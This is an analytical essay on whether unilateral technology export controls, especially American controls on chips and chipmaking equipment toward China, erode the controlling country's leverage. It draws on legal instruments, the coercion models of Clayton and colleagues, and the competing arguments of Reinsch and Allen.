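# Do Unilateral Technology Controls Erode the Controller's Leverage Over Time?

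## What technology controls do and what leverage means

An export control is a rule that forbids the transfer of goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or requires a licence for it. Governments use export controls to keep useful technology from rivals and as leverage, since a country that makes something others need can ask for something in return for selling it. But controls also give buyers a reason to find or build a replacement, and scholars and officials disagree about whether this erodes the controller's leverage, and how fast. In the eighteenth century, for example, Britain banned the export of cloth-making machines. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) notes that several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the ban to build up American manufacturing.

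In a more recent case, the US Congress put commercial satellites back under the rules for arms exports in 1998, which barred their sale to China. Alcatel Space, a French satellite maker, could still buy American components, but it needed Washington's approval to send a satellite containing them to China for launch. Alcatel looked for parts elsewhere, and in 2002 it began to market satellites as free of controlled American content. A Chinese rocket launched the first of them in April 2005. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, complained in 2010 that such products were drawing customers and engineers overseas. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, tells the same history and concludes that people have overstated its effect on American manufacturers.

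### The legal instruments

The United States runs two main licensing systems. The State Department handles arms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026), it applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) to everything on the United States Munitions List, and one of its offices approves or denies each application from a private company. The Commerce Department handles dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Commerce Control List and draws most of its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. AI chips and the machines that make them fall under Commerce.

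How an export is controlled depends a good deal on which list the item is on. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's study of encryption policy, compared the State Department's munitions list with the Commerce Department's list as they then stood. Officials put an item on the munitions list if it was military in character, whoever meant to use it, while the Commerce list defined items by measured performance. Commerce had to decide on a licence within 120 days, while State had no deadline. Commerce also had to consider foreign availability, meaning the existence of comparable products outside American reach, which State could ignore.

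The two systems also treat foreign products with American parts differently. Under ITAR's "look-through" rule, a single controlled part brings the whole foreign product under control, so Alcatel could escape ITAR only by using no American parts. Commerce generally does not control a foreign product if its American content is below a threshold of 25 or 10 percent, according to Mondaq's *What Every Multinational Should Know About US Export Controls*. But a Commerce rule of November 2026 moves closer to ITAR by dropping the threshold for advanced chips when the exporter knows they will serve Chinese companies through large data centres, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

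A licence is a permission with terms attached. A munitions exporter must state in the sales contract what the buyer may do with the goods, and a foreign buyer who breaks those terms can face charges in American courts or be cut off from all further American exports. Officials review each application under a stated policy, such as a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case" review, which means officials weigh the sale on its facts.

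Some controls apply to specific customers. The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that exporters need a licence to sell specified items to, including items that other customers could buy freely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that no American company, including Nvidia, can now sell it technology without a licence. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the terms, which include a presumption of denial for licence applications. Commerce's stated reason was the risk that the listed firms would help divert advanced chips to unauthorised users.

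The foreign direct product rule reaches furthest. It applies American law to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is such a product. For advanced computing chips, the rule covers every destination. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch, the German engineering company, used equipment derived from American technology to make sensors and automotive software for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm. Bosch needed an American licence even though the seller, factory and buyer were all foreign. In June 2026 the Commerce Department fined it about $36 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

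### Acting alone and acting together

A unilateral control is one that other capable supplier countries do not match. Under American law, national security controls follow a list agreed with other governments, while foreign policy controls may be unilateral, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* (2021). When a country acts alone, the target can buy from someone else, and the controlling country's firms lose the sale. But the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) notes that taking one supplier out of the market may still raise the price that the target pays to the others.

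During the Cold War the Western suppliers dealt with this through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in 1950 and came to include most members of NATO, along with Japan and Australia. It had no treaty and operated largely in secret, which suited European governments that might have been unable to defend an open arrangement at home. Its procedures gave it force. Each member could veto another's sale of certain highly controlled goods to a communist country, and under a "no-undercut" rule, if one member had refused to license a sale, no other member could make it. American aid also helped, because a 1951 law mentioned by Fergusson and colleagues required countries receiving it to comply with American export controls.

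CoCom's members still disagreed over how much to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc. Washington often wanted a near-total embargo, which cost it little because it traded little with the bloc. The Europeans traded more, and by the mid-1950s they had pressed CoCom into lifting controls on a number of goods. America's partners also noticed that it used the veto most and applied for the most exceptions.

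CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with a much wider membership that includes Russia. It also keeps lists of sensitive goods, but a member may export a listed item if it notifies the others. If another member has already refused the same sale, the exporting country only has to consult that member first. This is a far weaker check than CoCom's, and the United States has since turned to smaller groups of allies for its most important controls.

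The United States has also pressed those allies to adopt controls of their own. When it restricted exports to Russia in 2022, it exempted goods made in countries that adopted substantially similar restrictions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Firms in other countries remained subject to the American rule. The foreign direct product rule thus lets a country acting alone bind foreign suppliers without their consent, for as long as they need American tools. Like Alcatel, those suppliers can escape American controls by ceasing to rely on American technology.

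### Leverage, denial and conditional access

Leverage is the most that a target would give up to keep its access to a technology. It equals the gap between the target's position with the technology and its position without it:

leverage = value with access − value without access

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's AI industry produces 100 units of value a year if it can import the best chips, 70 if it can import only older ones, and 40 if it can import nothing from the controlling country and has to make chips at home or buy them elsewhere. The controlling country's leverage is then 60, the difference between 100 and 40. If it threatens to stop all sales unless the target accepts a condition that would reduce that value by 20, the target does better to accept, since it keeps 80 instead of falling to 40.

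| Supplier's policy | Target's output | Already lost to the control | Still to lose from a cut-off | Still to gain from full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Older chips only | 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total ban | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The losses the target has already suffered and those it could still suffer always add up to 60. When a supplier imposes losses to weaken the target, it reduces the losses it can still threaten by the same amount, and under a total ban it has nothing left to cut off.

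The supplier can of course offer to lift the ban, and on paper that offer is worth the full 60. In practice it is probably worth less. The target has to believe that supplies will continue after it has made its concession, and a supplier that has cut it off once has given it grounds for doubt. If the target puts the chance at one half, the offer is worth 30. (A formal model of coercion would add the supplier's own losses and what each side believes about the other.)

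Technology controls can aim at denial or conditional access. Denial means withholding a technology to weaken the target, regardless of how the target behaves. Conditional access means supplying it only while the recipient meets stated terms. The same legal instrument can serve both aims, and officials do not always choose between them. The National Research Council found that the encryption controls of the 1990s were meant both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to monitor and influence what companies sold, since every vendor that wanted to export needed the government's permission.

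American chip policy has the same mixture. In January 2026 the administration moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria. In principle, these criteria could also cover how a foreign developer handles the safety of its models.

The Entity List is an example of a threat held in reserve. In September 2025 Commerce extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Miller & Chevalier report that Commerce suspended this rule within two months because of trade negotiations with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, the affiliates keep access that they could still lose.

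The target's positions with and without access both change over time. Suppose that after five years its position without access has risen from 40 to 75. If full access is still worth 100, leverage has fallen from 60 to 25. But if the imported chips have also improved, so that full access would now be worth 150, leverage has risen to 75. A substitute that improves every year therefore reduces leverage only if it narrows the gap with the imported chips.

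### Three dates for a substitute

A substitute is a product, domestic or from a third country, that does the controlled product's job well enough for people to buy it. Claims about how long a control "worked" often fail to distinguish three dates that can be many years apart. The *first substitute* arrives when someone sells a usable alternative, *parity* when the alternative matches the original, and *market replacement* when alternatives hold most of the controlled market. Even the date of the first substitute can be unclear. Alcatel, for example, was marketing its satellite three years before one flew.

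Market replacement and parity can come in either order. A total ban, if it holds, gives substitutes the whole market on its first day, however poor they are, because customers have nothing else to buy. Market replacement then comes long before parity, and the target would still pay a good deal to have the original back. Where sales continue, a substitute may match the original while most customers stay with the supplier they know. The leverage has then largely gone, although the market figures have hardly moved. Volume also matters, because a substitute that equals the original but exists only in small numbers leaves most of the target's demand unmet.

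### Chips and the computing power behind AI

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Deposition machines lay a film over it, and the plant coats the film with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then projects a circuit pattern onto that layer. Chemicals wash away part of the layer to leave a stencil, and etching machines remove the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. The plant repeats this cycle many times to build billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength prints finer lines. A plant without EUV machines can print somewhat finer lines by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this takes more steps and tends to spoil more chips. Any of these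 steps can be a bottleneck, meaning a step that few suppliers can perform and the rest of the chain needs.

Training an advanced AI model takes far more arithmetic than one chip could finish in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many chips that run in parallel and constantly exchange results. Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that large-scale development often required thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. Older chips can do the same calculations, but the developer needs more of them, uses more electricity and loses more time moving data between chips.

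Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are an unusually good place for governments to intervene. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. A small number of firms also dominate chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication. Using this position to influence who develops AI, and how, is called compute governance. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls give people an incentive to evade them or to build a separate supply chain.

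A developer can also rent computing power instead of buying chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres in any country that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Renting lets a supplier threaten an immediate loss of computing power, because a data centre can shut out a tenant the same day. A ban on chip sales mainly affects future purchases, repairs and growth, since chips already delivered keep working.

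## The case that using controls wears out their power

When a country cuts off one customer, its other customers learn that their supplies depend on its politics. This gives them a reason to look for another source, and once they have one, they have less to fear from the next threat. In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the start of this process, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Finance, communications and trade run through networks with a few central hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Economists have since worked out how customers respond and why their response can leave that government with less power than before.

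### A model of threats and defences

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a dominant country, the "hegemon", and several smaller ones. Their main example is the system banks use to send money across borders, with the United States as the hegemon. Banks in each smaller country can use the hegemon's payment system, a domestic one or a mix of the two. Each system becomes more useful to a bank as more banks join it. The hegemon's system gains from users anywhere in the world, while a domestic system gains only from users in its own country.

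The model has three stages. First, each government sets taxes and subsidies on its own banks' use of the two systems, and it cannot change them later. The hegemon then makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer: pay a sum and use the two systems in the proportions the hegemon wants, or lose access to the hegemon's system. Finally, the banks do business under the terms they accepted, or without the hegemon's system if they refused.

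Write V for a bank's profit if it keeps its access, before it pays the hegemon anything, and V₀ for its profit if it refuses and has to rely on the home system. The bank will pay a sum T only if

V − T ≥ V₀

The most the hegemon can demand is therefore V − V₀, the same gap that defines leverage. In the model the hegemon demands all of it, so the bank ends up with V₀, the same as it would have had by refusing.

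The bank's government expects the hegemon to take everything above V₀, so the government gains nothing by making V larger and can help its banks only by raising V₀. The home system improves as more banks use it, and it loses any business that goes to the hegemon's system. The government's best policy is therefore to subsidise the home system and keep its banks off the hegemon's system altogether. When every government does this, the hegemon has no banks left to threaten.

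In the earlier example, the target produces 100 with full access to the hegemon's technology and 40 without it. If the hegemon takes the whole gap of 60, the target is left with 40. If the target instead shuts out the foreign technology from the start, its home industry gets every customer and grows larger, and the target might then produce 55. It prefers 55 to 40, although it could have produced 100 with access, and the hegemon collects nothing instead of 60. One country's exit also makes the hegemon's system less useful to the countries that remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop" and show that every country would have been better off if nobody had practised coercion or prepared for it.

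Complete separation is an extreme result from a deliberately simple model. In the general version of the model, countries still move away from whatever the hegemon controls, but not necessarily completely. The result also depends on economies of scale or on prices that respond to policy. If a home alternative worked equally well however few people used it, and prices stayed fixed, governments would have no reason to intervene. Chipmaking has very large economies of scale, so the condition probably holds there.

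The hegemon in this model loses power because others expect the threat, even though it never cuts anyone off. A real cut-off would therefore weaken the hegemon by changing what customers expect. The United States has given Chinese firms plenty of reason to change their expectations. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. By then, Chinese firms not on the list could reasonably wonder how long they would stay off it.

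Denial gives a target the same incentive as the most demanding coercion, because both leave it with V₀ whatever it does. The American chip controls of October 2022 were a form of denial. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists their goals as impairing Chinese AI and supercomputing, stopping China from designing and making its own high-end chips, and stopping it from building its own advanced chipmaking equipment. China could not regain access by meeting a condition, so it could improve its position only by evading the controls or replacing what it had lost.

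### Why a supplier can gain by limiting itself

Suppose the hegemon could commit in advance to taking only a small fraction of V, say a tenth. The target would keep 90 out of 100, much more than the 55 it could produce alone. Its government would want V to be large, since most of it would stay at home, and would let its firms use the foreign technology. The hegemon would collect 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that, when there are many countries, the hegemon gains from such a commitment as long as the fraction is small enough. The other countries also gain compared with separation. Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can serve this purpose, with a powerful country accepting rules that limit what it can extract and others staying in a system that it dominates.

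Such a promise is hard to make credible, because once other countries depend on the hegemon, it would do better to break the promise and demand the whole gap. Customers therefore look for restraints that the supplier cannot easily undo. Commerce's suspension of its rule on the affiliates of listed companies is a weak restraint by this standard. Because the suspension is temporary, those affiliates have little reason to stop preparing, and it gives them more time to do so.

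In a variant of the model, the hegemon wants political favours, such as votes at the United Nations, instead of money. It should sell cheaply, because the more a buyer gains from the trade, the more it has to lose from a cut-off. If the hegemon values a favour more than the target loses by granting it, its best price is below its own cost of production, provided the target has not already taxed the imports. Clayton and colleagues point out that China could have this kind of reason to subsidise its manufactured exports. Low prices do not solve the problem of trust, however, and a target that foresees the demands still puts all its resources into home production.

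### Why a small substitute can do much of the damage

Clayton and colleagues also estimate how much power the United States and China have over other countries. They define it as the logarithm of producers' profits with access minus the logarithm of their profits without it. Their working formula is

power = β/(1−β) × Σ Ω × 1/(1−ς) × ln[1 − R + R(1−ω)^((ς−1)/(σ−1))]

The sum runs over two sectors, finance and everything else. For each sector, Ω is its share of the target's spending, R is the share of that spending that goes abroad, and ω is the share of the foreign spending that the hegemon controls. σ measures how easily buyers can switch among foreign suppliers, ς measures how easily they can switch between foreign and home products, and β measures how output grows with inputs.

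Power rises faster and faster as ω approaches 1. The reason lies in the standard formula for the price of a group of products that can partly replace one another. If a supplier with a share s of spending withdraws, buyers have to make do with the remaining suppliers, and the price index of the group is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when buyers can switch more easily. The table gives the result for ε = 5 and for ε = 1.78, the value Clayton and colleagues use for financial services.

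| Share of the supplier that withdraws | Price multiplied by, if ε = 5 | Price multiplied by, if ε = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.11 | 46.6 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2.4 |

With ε = 5, a supplier that holds 95 percent of the market can raise its customers' prices by 111 percent if it stops selling to them. If a rival takes ten points of its share, the increase falls to 61 percent. For a supplier with half the market, losing ten points would make little difference, lowering the increase from 19 percent to 14. The loss matters more for the larger supplier because it triples the share of the market its customers can turn to, from 5 percent to 15.

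An alternative with a tenth of the market may already have removed much of the controller's leverage, even if full replacement is decades away. The lost leverage does not simply pass to the new supplier. A customer that buys a tenth of its supplies from China and the rest from America and its allies can withstand a good deal of American pressure without becoming much exposed to Chinese pressure.

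Russia is the paper's real-world example. After Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own system for messages between banks. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies' share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 percent to 84 percent. They calculate that the group's financial power over Russia roughly halved, partly because Russia was spending less on foreign financial services overall. This might help explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had less effect than many expected. But the data are poor, because Russia and China both have reasons to hide their dealings and statisticians fill the gaps with estimates. One of the available series shows hardly any fall in the Western share.

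The formula probably exaggerates what a small rival can do in chips, because it assumes that the remaining suppliers can take on extra customers without raising their prices. That is a fair assumption for bank messages, but a chip plant takes years to build, and a Chinese chipmaker with a tenth of the market could not quickly serve the other nine tenths. The model also leaves out the time it takes to develop an alternative, so it gives a reason to expect leverage to fall but doesn't estimate how soon.

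### Designing out and designing around

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a series of CSIS reports that began in 2024, the trade specialist William Reinsch and his colleagues distinguish two ways Chinese chip firms respond to American controls. Firms can "design out" American technology by buying the same kind of product from a Chinese firm or a supplier in a third country. Alcatel did this when it looked for satellite parts outside the United States. Firms can also "design around" American technology by developing a different technology that makes the American product unnecessary.

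The series opens with advanced packaging, which joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one. A chipmaker that cannot print finer lines can use packaging to recover part of the lost performance.

Designing around a controlled product is the harder response for the controlling country to deal with, because its rules describe the products that exist when officials write them. If the new method works, the old product stops being a bottleneck, however few companies can make it. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, has published a related warning that American controls risk relying on "mirage" chokepoints. Officials who find that a control is not working may extend it to more products, which would push more customers to look elsewhere.

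Designing out can also spread beyond the products on the control list. In their report on chipmaking equipment, Reinsch and colleagues at CSIS argue that broad American controls, which allies did not fully match, "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools of every kind. Chinese chipmakers had come to doubt whether American suppliers were reliable. Such doubt gives a firm reason to replace even the tools it can still buy freely, because it cannot know which ones Washington will restrict next.

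American suppliers have added to the worry by pulling back further than the law requires. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers that came under export controls, as the rules intended. The suppliers also became less likely to start doing business with other Chinese firms, probably because they feared that these firms might pass the technology on. A Chinese company can thus lose potential suppliers without appearing on any list, and it cannot win them back by behaving well.

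The Chinese government's response resembles the defences in the model. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes massive public investment, which acts as a subsidy for domestic products, and government procurement rules that reserve customers for them. In *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, Miao (2024) estimated a model of companies that manufacture chips for others and found that the best subsidy rate depends on the risk of a trade disruption, and is low when that risk is low. This gives a reason to expect more such support when supplies look insecure.

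It is much harder to say how much of China's effort the controls caused. China wanted to reduce its dependence before most of them existed, and a rise in spending after a control does not show what spending would have been without it. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, predicts that the current restrictions will speed up China's push for independence. The change has been slow in some products. In a later report for CSIS, Reinsch and a colleague found that American firms still dominated chip design software, and that recent figures pointed only to a slow decline in their share.

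### Lost sales and the next generation of chips

A supplier can keep its leverage over an improving rival by improving faster. But that takes money, and export controls reduce sales. In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, Reinsch argues that companies that do not make money will not invest in the next generation of technology, on which the American lead depends.

The argument is especially strong in chipmaking because so much of the cost comes before the first sale. American semiconductor firms spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. A company that sells more chips can spread this cost over more units, charge less for each one and put more into research. Losing a large market has the opposite effect. The same study cites New York Fed evidence that the affected American suppliers were not making up for the lost market with new relationships in allied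 countries.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, models a hypothetical complete break with China, which would go well beyond the present controls. In the model, American firms lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean firms gain about $21 billion, firms in the European Union $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion.

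On these figures, most of the business would at first go to companies in places friendly to the United States. American leverage would still fall, because China could buy elsewhere. But the United States could try to influence most of the new suppliers through diplomacy, which makes this a different problem from a self-sufficient China. The estimate also covers only the first year, when Chinese producers would have had little time to expand.

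CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries. It examined their research spending, patent filings and executives' statements to investors from 2017 onwards. The finding is a serious problem for the claim that controls soon erode the supplier's own lead, but it does not settle what would have happened without them. Demand for AI chips soared over the same years and could have hidden a loss, since companies could have raised their research budgets every year and still spent less than they would have with Chinese customers. The study also leaves open how quickly Chinese firms are building substitutes, which could reduce American leverage even if American research never slowed.

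### Selling enough to keep the target dependent

People who accept this reasoning often draw a practical conclusion from it: the United States should sell China enough chips to keep it dependent on American technology. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, Nvidia and American officials have all argued along these lines. Howard Lutnick, as commerce secretary, told the broadcaster CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to sell enough for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. (Nvidia would of course also earn money from the sales.)

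The sales are supposed to hold back Chinese chipmakers and keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. When a Chinese developer buys an American chip, a Chinese chipmaker loses a customer, along with its revenue and its feedback on what needs fixing. Developers write their software for the chips they have, so changing suppliers later means rewriting and retesting it. Continued sales also leave the United States with something to withhold, which a total ban would not. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, frames the choice as whether a China that relies on Western chips under American limits poses a lower long-term risk than a China with its own supply chain.

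Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, offer some support for the policy of keeping supply reliable. After a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, their price rose sharply, tenfold by some estimates. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, describes how Japan found other suppliers and paid for new production abroad. But China still dominates the refining of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with about 70 percent of world capacity on average. Buyers had known about this for years, but cheap, reliable imports weakened their efforts to build alternatives. That reliability seems to have protected China's position, even after the 2010 dispute frightened its customers.

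After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries replaced most of their Russian energy imports in less than two years, even though they had bought from Russia for decades. Their long dependence did not prevent a rapid exit once governments had decided on one. Oil and gas are much easier to replace than advanced chips, though, because other countries already produce them in quantity.

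The main objection to the policy is that a determined government can buy foreign technology while developing its own. China can import American chips for the AI it wants now and keep funding factories that will make replacements later. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government has directed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030. That programme began long before the 2022 chip controls. In early 2025, China's overall investment in chips dipped slightly, but its spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent.

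The model by Clayton and colleagues gives some support to this objection. In its simple version, a government subsidises its home industry at the same rate whether or not a hegemon exists, because the industry improves with scale and is worth subsidising anyway. Fear of coercion leads the government to add a barrier against imports. In the model, if the United States sold chips and China felt no threat, China would buy them and still subsidise its own producers. The sales would slow those producers by taking some of their customers, but would not end the subsidy. A government can also limit the slowdown by reserving part of its market for home products.

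The policy also lacks the commitment that makes restraint work in the model, where a supplier keeps its customers by giving up the ability to take everything from them later. Officials who say they are selling chips to keep China dependent have made no such commitment, and they have given the Chinese government a reason to limit its purchases. Quiet, predictable sales under rules that are hard to change would fit the theory better, but Chinese officials know that a president or Congress can rewrite American export rules at any time.

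Selling chips has a more immediate drawback, since the buyer can use them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that a shortage of computing power is now the main constraint on Chinese AI, and that Washington meant the controls to slow China's progress, not to stop it altogether. On this view, losing some leverage is acceptable if it delays China by a few years. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), an American research group, reasons that the controls make sense if transformative AI arrives within two or three years. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls will have hastened that.

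Anyone who hopes to use chips to influence AI safety needs the leverage to last for some time. Sastry and colleagues warned that a wholly separate Chinese supply chain, though extremely hard to build, would reduce the ability to govern AI through computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that chip features that could measure or limit use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. The concentration of chip manufacturing would let governments insist on such features, but it erodes by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one. If work began in 2026 and development took four years, the features would not be in wide use until 2034, two years too late in the pessimistic scenario.

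## The case that substitutes come anyway and bottlenecks last

If China would replace foreign chip technology whatever Washington did, the United States would preserve little by holding back. Gregory Allen, who then directed the AI centre at CSIS, made this case in late 2024 in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of the companies that make chipmaking equipment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

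1. China set out to replace foreign chipmaking tools before the United States began its modern controls.
2. Chinese industries have advanced fastest where the technology was easiest, whether or not the United States controlled it.
3. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew quickly both before and after the controls.
4. Controls deprive Chinese toolmakers of foreign parts and expert help.
5. So relaxing the controls would not end China's effort, and would make it easier.

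### China's plans and where they succeeded

In 2006 the Chinese government's long-range plan for science and technology called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and started several state "mega projects" to achieve it. A roadmap of September 2015, part of the industrial policy called Made in China 2025, then set targets for chipmaking tools. (The industry names each generation of chips in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation.)

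| Equipment | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for 90 to 32 nm chips | 50% Chinese-made | before 2020 |
| Lithography machines for 90 nm chips | 50% Chinese-made | before 2020 |
| Tools for 20 to 14 nm chips | 30% Chinese-made | before 2025 |
| Immersion DUV lithography, the most capable DUV type | production in China | before 2025 |
| EUV lithography | production in China | before 2030 |

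Allen dates the modern controls from April 2018, when the United States restricted sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. China's plans for self-reliance are clearly older. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) likewise traces Xi Jinping's demand for technological self-reliance to long-standing Communist Party doctrine.

But some export controls were already in place when the plans were written. Allen himself notes that for decades American policy had been to sell China older chipmaking tools and keep the advanced ones for allies, and that a government review said so explicitly in 2002. The 2006 plan therefore shows that China wanted independence before 2018, but it is poor evidence of what China would have wanted if the United States had sold it everything.

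Allen's best examples of substitution without controls are solar power and electric cars. The United States never restricted exports of the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the equipment. Tesla made a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018 and worked closely with local suppliers, which now also serve its competitors. More than 95 percent of the parts at its Shanghai factory come from China, and most of its early Chinese employees have reportedly moved to rival firms.

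Chip technology shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The research firm Bernstein judged in September 2024 that China would probably beat the targets it set in 2015 for designing and manufacturing chips, but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen takes this to mean that technical difficulty and market conditions predict China's progress better than export controls do.

These cases refute the idea that China builds substitutes only when someone cuts it off. They are weaker evidence on whether a cut-off speeds up that work, because the United States tends to control technologies that are hard to make. Chinese firms could therefore progress slowly in those industries and still move faster than they would have without controls. Allen acknowledges that solar equipment is much simpler than chip equipment, which makes it a weak comparison.

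Allen also collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It started low, grew very fast from 2015 and kept growing after the controls began, though more slowly since 2021. Export controls therefore do not appear to have started the growth. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese officials and chipmakers more eager to support local toolmakers, who could still buy American parts and advice. In his view, officials and chipmakers were almost as eager as they could be by 2022, so the new controls mainly cut off that American help. He also suggests that growth may have slowed because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling foreign tools and needed fewer local ones for a while.

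The figures leave out Huawei, which does not publish what it spends on chip equipment. This is a serious gap because Huawei was one of the main targets of American controls and probably had more reason than almost any other company to respond by spending more. If it did, the figures understate the effect of the controls.

### What the controls took away

Until October 2022, American companies could generally sell critical components to Chinese toolmakers and advise them on their designs. The large foreign toolmakers also helped Chinese chipmakers plan factories, install and repair machines, and solve production problems. Industry sources told Allen that this help sometimes included contract research on advanced chipmaking. The 2022 rules made it illegal to provide such help for advanced chips, but not for older ones.

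A control can also cripple a substitute that already exists. Allen's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gives the example of the first version of Huawei's Ascend 910, an AI chip. Huawei launched it in mid-2019, before Nvidia had begun selling an AI chip of the same manufacturing generation. Demand was strong because the Chinese leadership had ordered government agencies and many state companies to give up foreign technology within three years. Huawei designed the chip but relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture it. In 2020 an American rule temporarily cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei could not meet the demand.

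SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine in April 2018. The Dutch government stopped the sale under American pressure. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would otherwise have bought many more and become a close second to TSMC in advanced chips. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because only one company makes EUV machines and SMIC had no other way to get them.

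Allen uses a thought experiment to dispute the claim that selling technology preserves a lead. If the United States offered China as many nuclear submarines as American yards could build, those yards would earn more money for research and Chinese yards would lose orders, so by that reasoning the American lead should grow. Allen thinks this is obviously wrong, because China would buy the submarines, take them apart to copy them and keep funding its own yards, since it would never expect the sales to last.

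The submarine example is a good argument against the belief that chip sales would end a Chinese programme. Most advocates of sales claim only that they would slow the programme by taking some of its customers. The example is weak evidence on that claim, because the state is the only buyer of submarines and can keep ordering from its own yards if it chooses. Chinese AI companies buy chips partly on price and quality, at least when their government lets them.

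Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, such as Chinese investment in substitutes and American toolmakers moving production abroad, but few of the benefits. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes one such half measure, in which controls have kept EUV machines out of China but Chinese chipmakers still acquire and repurpose older immersion DUV machines.

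Partial controls look better if the goal is leverage, because a chipmaker that still relies on foreign DUV machines, parts and repairs can be threatened with losing them. Allen judges controls by how far they set China back, so he does not count this advantage.

### Whether fear of controls is an effect of controls

Allen concedes that the ZTE case made a huge impression in China and that the country's leaders treated it as a turning point that justified pursuing self-reliance. Pony Ma, chairman of the technology company Tencent, said in May 2018 that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. The central government told local governments to do everything they could to promote the chip industry.

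Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced chipmakers, began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its production, even though no significant American control applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites, and the company formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

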